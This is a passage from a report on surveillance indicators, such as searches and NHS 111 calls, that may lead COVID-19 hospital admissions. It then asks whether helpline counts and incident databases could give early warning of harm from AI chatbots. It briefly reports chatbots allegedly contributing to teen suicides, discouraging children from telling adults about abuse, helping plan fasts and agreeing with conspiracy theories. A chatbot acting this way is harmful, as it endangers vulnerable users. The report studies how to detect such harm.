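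The search terms came from earlier work that began with more than 1,000 candidates, including phrases from NHS 111 calls, symptoms, medicines and ways of asking for a test. Screening against national COVID-19 figures left 84. Counts for any one term are noisy in a small district, so Mellor and colleagues grouped similar terms, for example into common, rare and severe symptoms. They split NHS 111 contacts by age and by outcome (self-care, clinical assessment or an ambulance).

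They also rejected several sources at the start. GP calls didn't cover the whole country, school attendance figures arrived too late, and care home data lagged behind the epidemic. This makes sense for a health agency that wants a working system, but the five remaining sources were already the promising ones, so we can infer little from their leads about how often health data in general run ahead of admissions.

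Searches and calls are counted by district and admissions by hospital trust, and the two don't share boundaries. The researchers used six months of patient records to link districts to trusts. For example, if 70% of a district's COVID-19 patients had gone to one trust and 30% to another, the researchers could divide the district's calls in the same proportions.

They then smoothed each indicator and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 at each trust. They ran the Granger tests and cross-correlations separately for every trust and wave, and used dynamic time warping as a third method.

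### The leads, and how much of them an analyst could use

An earlier version of the paper by Mellor and colleagues lists how often each source released data and how old the newest figures were. A one-day delay means yesterday's figures are available today.

| Indicator | Release | Delay | Typical lead over admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | Daily | 1 day | 5 to 20 days |
| NHS 111 | Daily | 2 days | 5 to 20 days |
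| Rapid tests | Weekly | 1 day | −7 to 7 days |
| NHS COVID-19 app | Weekly | 2–3 days | −7 to 7 days |
| ZOE app | Irregular | About 1 day | −7 to 7 days, but longer in BA.1 |

A two-day delay cuts a five-day NHS 111 lead to three days and a 20-day lead to 18. Weekly releases shorten the lead much more. The newest figures from the NHS COVID-19 app were two or three days old on the day of a release and eight or nine days old by the day before the next, so even a seven-day lead could disappear before anyone saw the data. The rapid tests probably look better in the study than they did at the time, because only the final figures were available, and these included results that people had uploaded late.

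In the Granger tests, the best search and NHS 111 indicators had low p-values at most trusts, for both current admissions and those 14 days later, but even these indicators failed at several trusts. The ranking of the indicators also changed between waves. Rapid tests lagged behind admissions in the BA.1 wave, but had the most robust link with them while BA.2 was growing, as the link with NHS 111 weakened.

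The three methods sometimes disagreed. For NHS 111 contacts that led to a clinical assessment of someone under 20, dynamic time warping gave a lead of more than ten days over admissions in the first two waves. But some correlations between these contacts and admissions 14 days later were negative, which could mean that the contacts lagged behind admissions or that the two series were out of phase at that shift. In the BA.2 wave, searches for rare symptoms had a long lead by time warping and a shorter one by cross-correlation. These differences make any single figure in the range of 5 to 20 days unreliable for planning.

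An indicator with a short lead could still be useful. Data from the NHS COVID-19 app matched admissions best at a short time shift, but the peak in correlation was broad, so the data still correlated strongly with admissions 14 days later in all three waves.

### Why the leads changed

Some of the changes came from the virus and the population's immunity to it. New variants differed in how often they put people in hospital, and vaccination and past infection changed who became seriously ill. The same number of calls could therefore precede a different number of admissions, after a different delay. Admissions also come mostly from older people, so a wave that starts among the young can show up in searches and calls well before it leads to many admissions.

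Other changes came from the indicators themselves. Fewer people tested themselves once they had to pay, and people search for COVID-19 more when it is in the news. These influences vary by place as well as over time, and some indicators led admissions at some trusts but lagged them at others. At one large Manchester trust, an indicator that clearly led admissions in the first wave peaked on the same days as admissions in the BA.2 wave.

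ZOE's symptom reports had a median lead of more than ten days in BA.1, but the lead shrank in BA.2. Mellor and colleagues think this was probably because people had stopped using the app. A steady loss of users alone would, if anything, lengthen the lead by making reports peak earlier, because the number of people reporting would already be falling while infections were still rising. The loss more likely shortened the lead by thinning data that were already so sparse that the researchers had to combine all ages within each district. The ZOE data also stopped partway through BA.2, so the two waves aren't fully comparable.

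### What smoothing may have done to the p-values

If an indicator contained no information about admissions, its p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about 6 of the 121 trusts would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The best search and NHS 111 indicators had p-values below 0.05 at far more trusts than that. If the tests were valid, this would be strong evidence that these indicators contain information about admissions.

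The smoothing makes this result doubtful because LOESS normally uses data from later days to estimate earlier figures. This can create a false lead of a few days, which a test with lags of one to three days is especially likely to detect.

Smoothing also ties each day's value closely to the one before, and Mellor and colleagues apparently smoothed the admissions too. If three lags don't account for all of that smoothness, the regression's errors will be correlated from day to day. The F test assumes independent errors, so its p-values will be too small. Testing many trusts doesn't correct this, because the same smoothing biases all their p-values in the same direction, and neighbouring trusts go through much the same wave.

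The test at 14 days is less affected by data leaking from later days, unless the smoothing window was very wide. But two-week-ahead predictions made on consecutive days share 13 of their 14 days, so their errors tend to be similar, and this again makes the p-values too small.

The leads from cross-correlation are more reliable. Symmetric smoothing broadens the correlation peak but hardly moves it. The app and rapid-test data were smoothed in the same way and showed no consistent lead, so smoothing can't fully explain the leads found for searches and calls. The ranking of the indicators is therefore better evidence than the p-values.

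### Did the indicators improve forecasts?

Forecasting admissions that were not used to fit the model avoids most of these problems. In *Real-time COVID-19 hospital admissions forecasting with leading indicators and ensemble methods*, Mellor, Christie and colleagues (2023) tried this with searches and NHS 111 data, the two sources that had done best. UKHSA used their forecasts during 2022 to advise the health service.

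The researchers' main model without indicators estimated how fast admissions were growing at each trust, using data from other trusts in the region as well, and projected that growth forward. The indicator models predicted admissions from searches, calls or online enquiries. A 14-day forecast could use only indicator values from at least 14 days before the admissions being predicted. Because nobody knows at the start of a wave how far the indicators will lead admissions, the researchers included a range of longer delays and used the lasso, a method that drops predictors that contribute little.

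The forecasts were scored on two waves. The interval score in the table rises when a forecast range is wider or misses the true figure, so lower scores are better.

| Model | BA.4/5: 7 days | 14 days | 21 days | Winter 2022–23: 7 days | 14 days | 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions only | 0.897 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 0.697 | 0.828 | 1.06 |
| Google searches | 0.955 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.680 | 0.745 | 0.824 |
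| NHS 111 calls | 0.979 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.759 | 0.801 | 0.820 |
| NHS 111 online | 0.974 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 0.692 | 0.744 | 0.808 |
| Average of all four | 0.875 | 0.919 | 0.986 | 0.674 | 0.729 | 0.795 |

In the BA.4/5 wave, the indicator models were 6% to 9% worse than the admissions-only model a week ahead, about equal at two weeks and better at three weeks. In the winter wave, the models using searches and online enquiries were about 10% better at two weeks, and all three indicator models were more than 20% better at three weeks. The winter wave is the fairer test, because most of the BA.4/5 wave fell within the period the researchers used to choose the indicators.

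Some of the improvement may come from the different structure of the indicator models rather than from the indicators. The researchers didn't run the same models with the indicators removed or replaced by noise, a check McDonald and colleagues ran in the United States. Adding more indicators didn't reliably help. A model that combined searches, calls and online enquiries scored 1.07 at two weeks in BA.4/5, worse than any of the three separately.

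The indicators helped most around the peak, when the admissions-only models kept extrapolating growth and overshot. The indicator models mostly avoided this, but their forecasts rose too slowly during the growth phase, and in the winter wave they were even slower in the weeks before the peak. This matters for early warning because the signals were better at showing that a wave was about to end than at showing how fast it was growing. Averaging the four models worked best, partly because the indicator models predicted too few admissions during growth and the admissions-only model predicted too many, so their errors offset one another.

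In *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, Meakin, Abbott and colleagues (2022) found that even confirmed local cases improved admission forecasts only in some circumstances, and that the benefit depended on forecasting the cases themselves well.

UKHSA later relied less on the indicators. In the winter of 2023–24, forecasters used the indicator models sporadically for COVID-19 and intermittently for influenza, according to *Forecasting COVID-19, Influenza and RSV hospitalisations over winter 2023/24 in England* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2024). *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) describes the following winter's models, none of which used searches or NHS 111 data. The models used recent admissions, apart from one influenza model that used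 growth rates from earlier seasons.

Poor performance may be one reason. In the hospital study, Mellor and colleagues had expected some signals to weaken as public attention to COVID-19 fell and other infections with similar symptoms returned. Convenience may be another, because the team had one day to produce each set of forecasts and wanted every model to run in under 15 minutes, which favours models that use only one data source.

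### NHS 111 reports and deaths

In an earlier study, *Analysis of temporal trends in potential COVID-19 cases reported through NHS Pathways*, Leclerc, Nightingale and colleagues (2021) counted reports of possible COVID-19 symptoms to NHS 111 and to 999, the emergency number, in spring 2020. The correlation between reports and hospital deaths was highest, at 0.94, when reports were compared with deaths 16 days later. In a simple model, every 1,000 extra reports were followed after 16 days by about two extra deaths.

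The delay is medically plausible. Most estimates of the time from admission to death were below ten days, which leaves about a week between the first call and hospital admission. But the correlation is based on only 20 days of overlapping data from a single wave, and it was almost the same for delays of 16 to 19 days.

The correlation may also have risen because shifting the data changes which days are compared. Reports were already falling when the data began on 18 March, while deaths rose until about 10 April. With no shift, the comparison pairs several weeks of rising deaths with falling reports. Each extra day of shift removes an early day of rising deaths, so the correlation would tend to increase even if the reports contained no information about later deaths. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation fell again for shifts longer than 19 days, but it makes 0.94 much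 less impressive. Leclerc and colleagues warn that the link needs testing outside a declining epidemic, and that news coverage could have changed how readily people reported symptoms.

Moore, Rosato and Maskell (2022), in *Refining epidemiological forecasts with simple scoring rules*, used NHS 111 reports more flexibly, fitting one model of the epidemic to calls, admissions and deaths together. The model let the number of calls per infected person change every four weeks, but the number of admissions per infected person only every twelve. UKHSA used a slightly more sophisticated version for its weekly estimates of how fast the virus was spreading. The calls were useful in this model without a fixed lead because it could adjust when people's behaviour changed.

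### The conditions that made the method work

The hospital study concerned one illness, whereas Morbey, Charlett and colleagues (2020), in *Can syndromic surveillance help forecast winter hospital bed pressures in England?*, looked at emergency admissions for all causes over five winters. GP consultations for flu-like illness peaked around the New Year in one season and in late March in another, but total admissions peaked on 29 or 30 December every year. Since the date of the peak could already be predicted from the calendar, no indicator could give earlier warning of it.

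The indicators helped to predict how high the peak would be in unusual seasons, such as the winters of 2014–15 and 2017–18, but some helped far more than others. The time of year, the long-term trend and holidays explained about 62% of the variation in total admissions. Adding cold and flu calls to NHS 111 raised this only to 63%, while adding GP consultations for upper respiratory infections raised it to 73%. For babies under one, GP consultations for lower respiratory infections cut the average forecast error from 24 admissions a day to 14, while the NHS 111 calls barely changed it. Calls that track one illness well can easily add little to a forecast of total admissions, which include heart attacks and falls.

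The path from symptom to admission also has to stay much the same. People with COVID-19 usually fell ill, then looked for advice and then, in a minority of cases, got worse. Publicity can increase calls without a matching rise in the illness being tracked. In December 2022, group A streptococcus infections in children were unusually common and heavily reported in the news. Morbey, Todkill and colleagues were using NHS 111 calls about coughs in young children to track a different infection, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), as described in *Using machine learning to forecast peak health care service demand in real-time* (2025). Those calls reached 1,843 a day, 39% above the previous record. Emergency visits for bronchiolitis, which RSV often causes, had peaked a week earlier and showed no matching second surge. Someone watching only the calls could have concluded that RSV was exceptionally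 widespread.

The lead was visible only because daily counts were large. National COVID-19 admissions peaked at more than 1,200 a day in the BA.4/5 wave and about 600 a day the following winter. Averaged over 121 trusts, those peaks were only about ten and five admissions a day per trust, and counts were lower at other times. With numbers this small, chance alone can easily change a trust's count by a third or more from one day to the next. This helps to explain why the researchers needed so much smoothing, and why leads that looked clear in aggregate were unreliable locally.

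Finally, the outcome series was reliable. Every NHS trust reported daily, using a positive test as the criterion, and although some entries were missing or wrong, the gaps were small enough to fill. Kennedy and colleagues report that, in the test records UKHSA used for its 2024–25 forecasts, later corrections changed the COVID-19 counts by only 1.3% on average. When an indicator failed to match admissions, researchers could therefore usually attribute the mismatch to the indicator. If an outcome series is late, patchy or dependent on publicity, researchers cannot tell whether an indicator is poor or is good but being compared with the wrong dates.

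## How AI harm is formally reported, and how late

No organisation counts harm from AI chatbots the way England's hospital trusts counted COVID-19 admissions, which they reported every morning. The public record depends mostly on journalists and on families who sue. Laws that require companies to report harm either leave out most chatbot cases or don't require anyone to publish the reports. In four widely publicised deaths, the public took between 137 and 678 days to learn that a chatbot might have been involved.

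### Databases built from news stories

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems reportedly caused harm. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports about the same event into a single incident. For example, *Incident 826* concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. The entry contains 38 reports, most of them about the lawsuit his mother later filed against the company.

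The editors don't date every incident the same way. Setzer's entry carries the date of his death, 28 February 2024. *Incident 1192*, about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, also carries the date he died, 11 April 2025. But *Incident 1190*, about 29-year-old Sophie Rottenberg, is dated 18 August 2025, about six months after her death. That is the day *The New York Times* published her mother's essay about Sophie's conversations with ChatGPT.

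The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors to collect news stories, group them, and add AI-generated summaries and labels, so its dates follow the news. The OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) lists Raine's death under 27 August 2025, the day after his parents sued. *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) lists it again under 20 April 2026, because his mother was campaigning for new legislation. *14-Year-Old's Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (2024) lists Setzer's death under the date of an article on a Spanish fact-checking site, 280 days after he died and six weeks after the lawsuit.

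Some entries group related articles rather than describe one event. *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* combines articles from five days in November 2025, including several opinion pieces, a story about leaked chats in which ChatGPT agreed with conspiracy theories, and the same television fact-check from two stations. The monitor labels the group as one incident involving death and psychological harm.

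Both databases are open to the public and can include a story soon after it appears. Most of the delay is between the harm and the first story.

### What companies must report by law

Several laws now require AI companies to report certain harms to a public authority. The table includes the EU's 2026 postponements and gives the state laws' terms as enacted.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start | What the public sees |
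|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to mental health | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | August 2025 (August 2027 for older models) | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days after learning of the incident | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | No duty to publish |
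| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | January 2027 | No duty to publish individual reports |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | None: a yearly count of referrals to crisis services | Once a year | First report due July 2027 | Data on a state website |

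The duty most relevant to chatbots such as ChatGPT is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Under Commitment 9 of the code, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a company has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, compared with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company must then update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

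These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, which can be long after the harm. If the code had covered Raine's death in California, and OpenAI had first learned of it from his parents' lawsuit, the 10 days would have ended on 5 September 2025, 147 days after he died.

Companies that sign the code also commit to looking for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases. This should uncover some cases they would otherwise miss, but it means that some official reports will be based on news stories and so come after them.

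Article 73 of the Act covers AI systems in uses the EU considers high-risk, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. It generally allows 15 days for a report, 10 if someone has died, and two for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) page on its draft reporting guidance gave August 2026 as the start date. But in July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

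The amendment does not name Article 73 among the delayed provisions, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, so the reporting duty seems to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply yet, so it probably has no practical effect before December 2027. Even then, systems already on the market will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly or public authorities use them. Using an ordinary chatbot for company or advice isn't on the list of sensitive uses, so Article 73 wouldn't cover most of the mental-health harms discussed here anyway.

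The amendment could make the reports easier to count. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report incidents to the AI Office, which also receives the Article 55 reports. Until now, the two kinds of report were due to go to different authorities. Isaak Mengesha and colleagues point out in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* that the Act does not require those authorities to combine the reports or share them with the public.

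The American laws on the largest models are narrower still. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even a hundred suicides after months of conversation with a chatbot would not meet it, because each would be a separate incident. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had laws requiring reports of AI incidents.

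SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. A referral made on 1 January 2026 could therefore take up to 18 months to be reported to the state. The count could also rise because a company got better at detecting suicidal messages, even if no more users were in danger. One figure a year is also far too little data to detect a lead of days or weeks.

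### Four deaths

For four deaths, public sources give both the date of death and the date someone first publicly linked it to a chatbot. The dates come from the AI Incident Database, with two exceptions. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) places Rottenberg's death in early February 2025, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports the Raine lawsuit. The day counts run from the death to the first public record.

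| Person | Death | First public record of a link to a chatbot | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta, 13 | 8 November 2023 | Lawsuit, 16 September 2025 | 678 |
| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | 28 February 2024 | Lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | 237 |
| Sophie Rottenberg, 29 | Early February 2025 | Newspaper essay, 18 August 2025 | About 190 to 198 |
| Adam Raine, 16 | 11 April 2025 | Lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | 137 |

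The lawsuits allege that the chatbots contributed to the deaths. Google and Character.AI settled with Setzer's family in January 2026, so a court is unlikely to rule on that allegation in his case. The delays are the same whether or not the allegations are true.

In the longest case, much of the delay passed before the family knew that a chatbot might be involved. According to The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), Peralta's parents received a police report six months after her death noting that Character.AI had been open on her phone. Her mother didn't know the app and associated it with her daughter's interest in Disney characters and anime. In 2025 her mother found social media posts that Peralta had made about her mental health, and contacted a law firm. A lawyer there noticed that Peralta's notebooks repeated the phrase "I will shift", which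 Setzer had also written repeatedly. A consultant then recovered Peralta's conversations from the phone.

Rottenberg's parents also learned about the chatbot by chance. NPR reports that her best friend visited months after the death, asked to look at her laptop, and found the conversations. Her parents decided not to sue, so there is no court filing. Her mother is a journalist, which probably helps explain why there is a public record.

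A legal deadline would do little to shorten this part of the delay. A company can't report a death it doesn't know about, and the family may be the only people able to connect the death with the app. The company may have the conversations, but they may not show that the user died.

The delays also changed the order of the cases, so that Peralta, the first of the four to die, was the last to appear in the public record. The deaths took place over 17 months, but three of the four cases became public within 30 days, between 18 August and 16 September 2025. A chart based on publication dates would show a cluster of harm in late summer, although all four people had by then been dead for at least four months.

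Reports can prompt more reports, so part of such a cluster can appear even if the number of new deaths isn't rising. Peralta's lawyer recognised the phrase in her notebooks because of Setzer's case, and other families may look through old phones and laptops after reading about a lawsuit.

These four cases were all publicised, so they can't show how long reports usually take. A death that nobody connects with a chatbot is never reported, so it has no delay to measure. Recent deaths with long delays are also missing, because they haven't become public yet. If someone died on the same day as Raine and the case took as long to surface as Peralta's, it would become public only in February 2027. The typical delay may well be longer than these four cases suggest, even among deaths that eventually become public.

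The delays matter because companies sometimes change their products once a case is public. According to The Washington Post, Character.AI announced a pop-up directing users to a crisis line the day after Setzer's mother sued. By then her son had been dead for nearly eight months and Peralta for almost a year. An earlier signal might have prompted the change sooner, although a company may respond more readily to a lawsuit than to a rise in helpline calls.

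### How 77 entries became three cases

Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and 2025. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries concerned individual suicides. Of the 2025 entries, six concerned an individual's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three described safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three were composite stories about the problem in general.

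The composite stories make a meaningful count of victims impossible. The researchers' software estimated how many instances of harm each entry described. The total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the 2025 total came from two entries, one about OpenAI's own figures on users who show signs of suicidal thinking and one about chatbot characters that appeared to promote self-harm and other dangers.

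The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They put the number of people harmed in 2025 at four, so one of the three cases apparently had two victims.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: entries about individuals | 2 | 6 |
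| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases | 1 | 3 |

An increase from one to three could easily be chance, even though an increase from eight to 77 looks like an emergency. If each of four cases were equally likely to fall in either year, at least three would fall in the second year 31% of the time. For the AI Incident Database, with two individual cases in one year and six in the next, the same calculation gives about 14%. These counts are too small to show whether harm grew a great deal. It may have, since the databases record only a tiny part of it. From company figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate millions of harmful conversations a year.

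The databases are also skewed because they depend on news reports. They over-represent sudden, dramatic events in English-speaking countries and under-represent slow or widespread harms. A teenager's death can lead to dozens of articles, while a user who gradually stops seeing friends and loses a job is unlikely to appear at all.

### Why these counts can't be the outcome in a Granger test

A Granger test needs an outcome with enough variation to predict. The OECD data contain four individual cases over the 104 weeks of 2024 and 2025, which would give a weekly series of four ones and 100 zeros.

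Suppose an invented indicator stays flat for two years except for a one-week spike, and one of the four cases happens to follow within three weeks. In a test with three weekly lags, the F statistic comes to about 10. By the usual tables, a value this high would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. But if the cases are well spread out, a spike in a randomly chosen week has about a 12% chance of being followed by one within three weeks. The tables are wrong here because they assume either that the prediction errors follow a bell curve or that there is enough data for their shape not to matter, whereas with four cases a single coincidence decides the result.

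Grouping the cases by month doesn't solve the problem. It leaves 24 observations. A test with three lags can use 21 of them, and has seven coefficients to estimate. Monthly totals would also hide most leads of a few days or weeks.

Using all 85 raw entries would provide more data, but the extra entries would track news coverage rather than new harm. When a family sues, people search for the story, some of them call helplines, and journalists publish follow-up articles for weeks. Searches in the first week will then help predict database entries in the second. A Granger test could correctly detect this relationship, and an analyst could mistake it for early warning of harm, even though the death behind the story had happened months before.

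Dating each case by when the harm happened instead of when it made the news would avoid this mistake, but recent months would always look safer than they were because many of their cases would not yet have come to light. If helpline calls were rising at the same time, they would seem to predict a fall in harm. Epidemiologists can correct for late reports by estimating what share of cases usually arrives after one month, two months and so on. They need many cases with known delays, and four deaths with delays from 137 to 678 days are far too few.

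A better outcome series would record the date of the harm, contain at least a few cases in most weeks, and use the same criteria throughout, regardless of news coverage. For harms too private or widespread for incident reports to capture, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the chatbots. Surveys can show how common a harm is, but few are run often enough to detect a two-week lead. Companies could provide daily data, but outsiders would have to trust their definitions and know when those definitions changed. The most promising alternatives are probably clinical records, such as emergency visits, for mental-health crises and dated fraud complaints for scams.

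Companies' reports to the AI Office could eventually form another such series. Under the code of practice, companies should report the start and end dates of each incident, or the best available estimates, so the office could publish monthly counts by date of harm without naming anyone. The counts would still depend partly on news coverage, because companies find some incidents there, but each incident would have a date for the harm as well as for the report.

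Even without a usable outcome series, the news databases can help measure how long before each case became public a signal appeared, because they record roughly when that happened. For example, if a helpline had noticed an unusual rise in calls about chatbots by 1 June 2025, the signal would have come 78 days before the Rottenberg essay, 86 days before the Raine lawsuit and 107 days before the Peralta lawsuit, but after all four deaths.

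## Helpline calls

Helplines often hear from people in trouble long before journalists or courts do. How soon anyone else can learn of a new problem depends largely on what the helpline counts. Most services publish only the total number of calls, texts and chats they receive. A count of tagged contacts, those whose notes mention AI or a chatbot, would be more useful for early warning. Childline, a British children's helpline run by the charity NSPCC, has released such a count.

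### From a session to a published figure

Suppose a child contacts Childline on 1 April 2025 and mentions ChatGPT. The counsellor writes free-text notes on the session, presumably the same day. The NSPCC produces its counts by searching all the counsellors' notes for keywords, as it explains in *The government must be tougher on social media platforms*. It then publishes the result or gives it to a journalist. *Children Are Turning To AI Chatbots For Mental Health Support* (Martin, 2026), in the British political magazine The House, reported the count for April to September 2025.

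| Step | Time since the session on 1 April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Counsellor writes the notes | Probably the same day |
| Staff could search the notes | Probably the next day |
| The six-month counting period ends | 182 days |
| The figures appear in The House | At least 275 days |

Almost all the delay comes from decisions about when to count and publish. The NSPCC could presumably run the same search every night, but readers of The House saw the figures only after the Rottenberg essay and the Raine and Peralta lawsuits. Someone inside the charity could have seen the rise much sooner, since tagged sessions averaged 14 a week, up from fewer than four a week a year earlier.

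Changing the search keywords can also create a false rise. New chatbots keep appearing, and some of their names are awkward to search for (Claude is also a first name and Gemini a star sign). When staff add a name to the list, they need to search the old notes for it too, or the count will go up on the day the list changes.

### Childline's 367 sessions

Between April and September 2025, Childline delivered 367 counselling sessions that mentioned AI, chatbots or related terms, over four times as many as in the same months of 2024. Wellbeing, which includes mental health, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, was the subject of 191 of the 2025 sessions.

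The 367 tagged sessions were an estimated 0.46% of all Childline sessions in those six months. According to NSPCC's *More than half of all Childline counselling sessions support children*, Childline delivered 82,882 sessions on mental and emotional health in the year to March 2025, and these made up 52% of its support. That implies about 159,000 sessions a year, or 80,000 in six months. The estimate assumes that Childline was about as busy in 2025–26 as the year before, and that sessions divide evenly between the two halves of the year. If the true total was 10% higher or lower, the share would be about 0.4% to 0.5%.

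Of the 367 sessions that mentioned AI, 191 (52%) were about wellbeing. Mental health accounted for the same share of all Childline sessions the year before. The categories may not match exactly, but sessions that mentioned AI were apparently no more likely than others to be about mental health. If chatbots came up mainly because they had caused a crisis, the share should be higher.

A helpline session that mentions a technology does not necessarily involve harm from it. The NSPCC warns that mentions of TikTok in its notes include neutral and positive experiences, and less than a third of the sessions that mentioned TikTok were about online problems. A search for "AI" would presumably also find sessions about fake nude images, which are a serious harm but not one caused by a conversation with a chatbot.

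Some of the cases Martin describes are clearly harmful. Children told Childline that they had used AI to plan long fasts, and some chatbots discouraged children from telling a safe adult about abuse. Other cases are harder to classify. A 12-year-old girl said that ChatGPT had told her she might have anxiety or depression, and that she had started to think she might. The chatbot may have worried a healthy child or helped an anxious one recognise the problem and ask for help.

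Greater use explains part of the fourfold rise. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 12 to 21 who had used chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year, an increase of 47%. If use among British children grew at the same rate, mentions per user still rose to at least 2.7 times their earlier level. That could mean more harm per user, but children may also have become more willing to talk about chatbots. Disclosure could increase a lot, because HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 63% of the young people in the survey who used chatbots for such advice had told nobody.

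Counsellors' behaviour may have changed too. After the Raine lawsuit made headlines in August 2025, a counsellor who had read about it might ask about ChatGPT, or write down a passing mention that would not have seemed worth recording a year earlier.

Figures from Mind, a mental-health charity in England and Wales, suggest that this effect can be large. *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) reports that Mind received no safeguarding concerns about AI before 2026, but that nearly 10% of all concerns between January and early July were about AI. Millions of people were already using chatbots in 2025, so it's more likely that people started to recognise and report the harm in 2026 than that the harm itself began then.

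### Total volume

The total volume of contacts doesn't depend on what counsellors choose to write down, but many other things affect it and could hide an effect of chatbots. By March 2026, 988, the American suicide and crisis line, was receiving 15% more calls, texts and chats than a year earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). KFF, a health-policy research organisation, thinks growing awareness of the number probably contributed to the growth since the line's launch. In 2025 the government closed a special service for young LGBTQ+ people that had taken 10% of all contacts, which may have slowed the growth.

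Even a large change in tagged contacts has little effect on Childline's total. The fourfold rise added about 275 sessions to a half-yearly total of about 80,000, or a third of one percent.

Helpline totals respond quickly to events that affect a whole country. The Irish youth charity spunout's text line, Text About It, handles about 135 conversations a day. On 6 October 2020, when Ireland's "level 3" COVID-19 restrictions first applied nationwide, it handled 654, according to spunout's *250,000 Conversations* (2026). A chatbot update that harmed a few dozen people would not cause a comparable increase.

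People outside the helplines also get the totals late. In February, spunout (2026) published its count for 2025, which was up 9.4% on the previous year. Crisis Text Line, an American text service, released its *2025 National Mental Health Insights* (2026) in April. Kids Help Phone's *Rise in overnight demand for mental health support* (2026) reports that overnight texts in Canada rose by 24% in a year. Among these sources, the figures published with the least delay are in Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026), which covers one state.

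| Service | Newest data | Available to the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 988 in Alabama | February 2026 | March 2026 | About a month at most |
| spunout | December 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 5 weeks |
| Kids Help Phone | June 2026 | 10 August 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Crisis Text Line | December 2025 | April 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| 988 nationally | March 2026 | Still the newest on 14 July 2026 | At least 15 weeks |

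None of these figures shows how many contacts were about AI. According to GAO, the US Congress's auditor, the agency in charge of 988 measures its capacity mainly by the number of contacts, the share that counsellors answer and how long they take to answer. Samaritans, which runs Britain's best-known suicide helpline, describes its concerns about chatbots at length in its briefing *AI Chatbots* (2026), but doesn't say how many callers mention AI. It is also researching how people use AI when they are suicidal.

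Crisis Text Line is probably in the best position to produce a count of contacts that mention AI. People contacted it more than 1.5 million times in 2025, a record, according to its *Annual Trends* (2026). If the share that mentioned AI was the same as at Childline, about 19 contacts a day would have mentioned it. A text service also has the person's own words, so it could search those instead of a counsellor's notes, and changes in what counsellors record would not affect the count. It could also search older messages for the same keywords to produce counts for earlier years, as far back as its records and privacy rules allow.

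### More calls from safer chatbots

A rise in tagged contacts can also mean that chatbots are getting safer, because some of these contacts may be chatbot referrals, which people make because a chatbot told them to seek help. NPR reports that most companies tightened their safeguards in the year to August 2026, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT now directs American users at risk to 988. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes how the app also shows local helplines that a user can message with one click.

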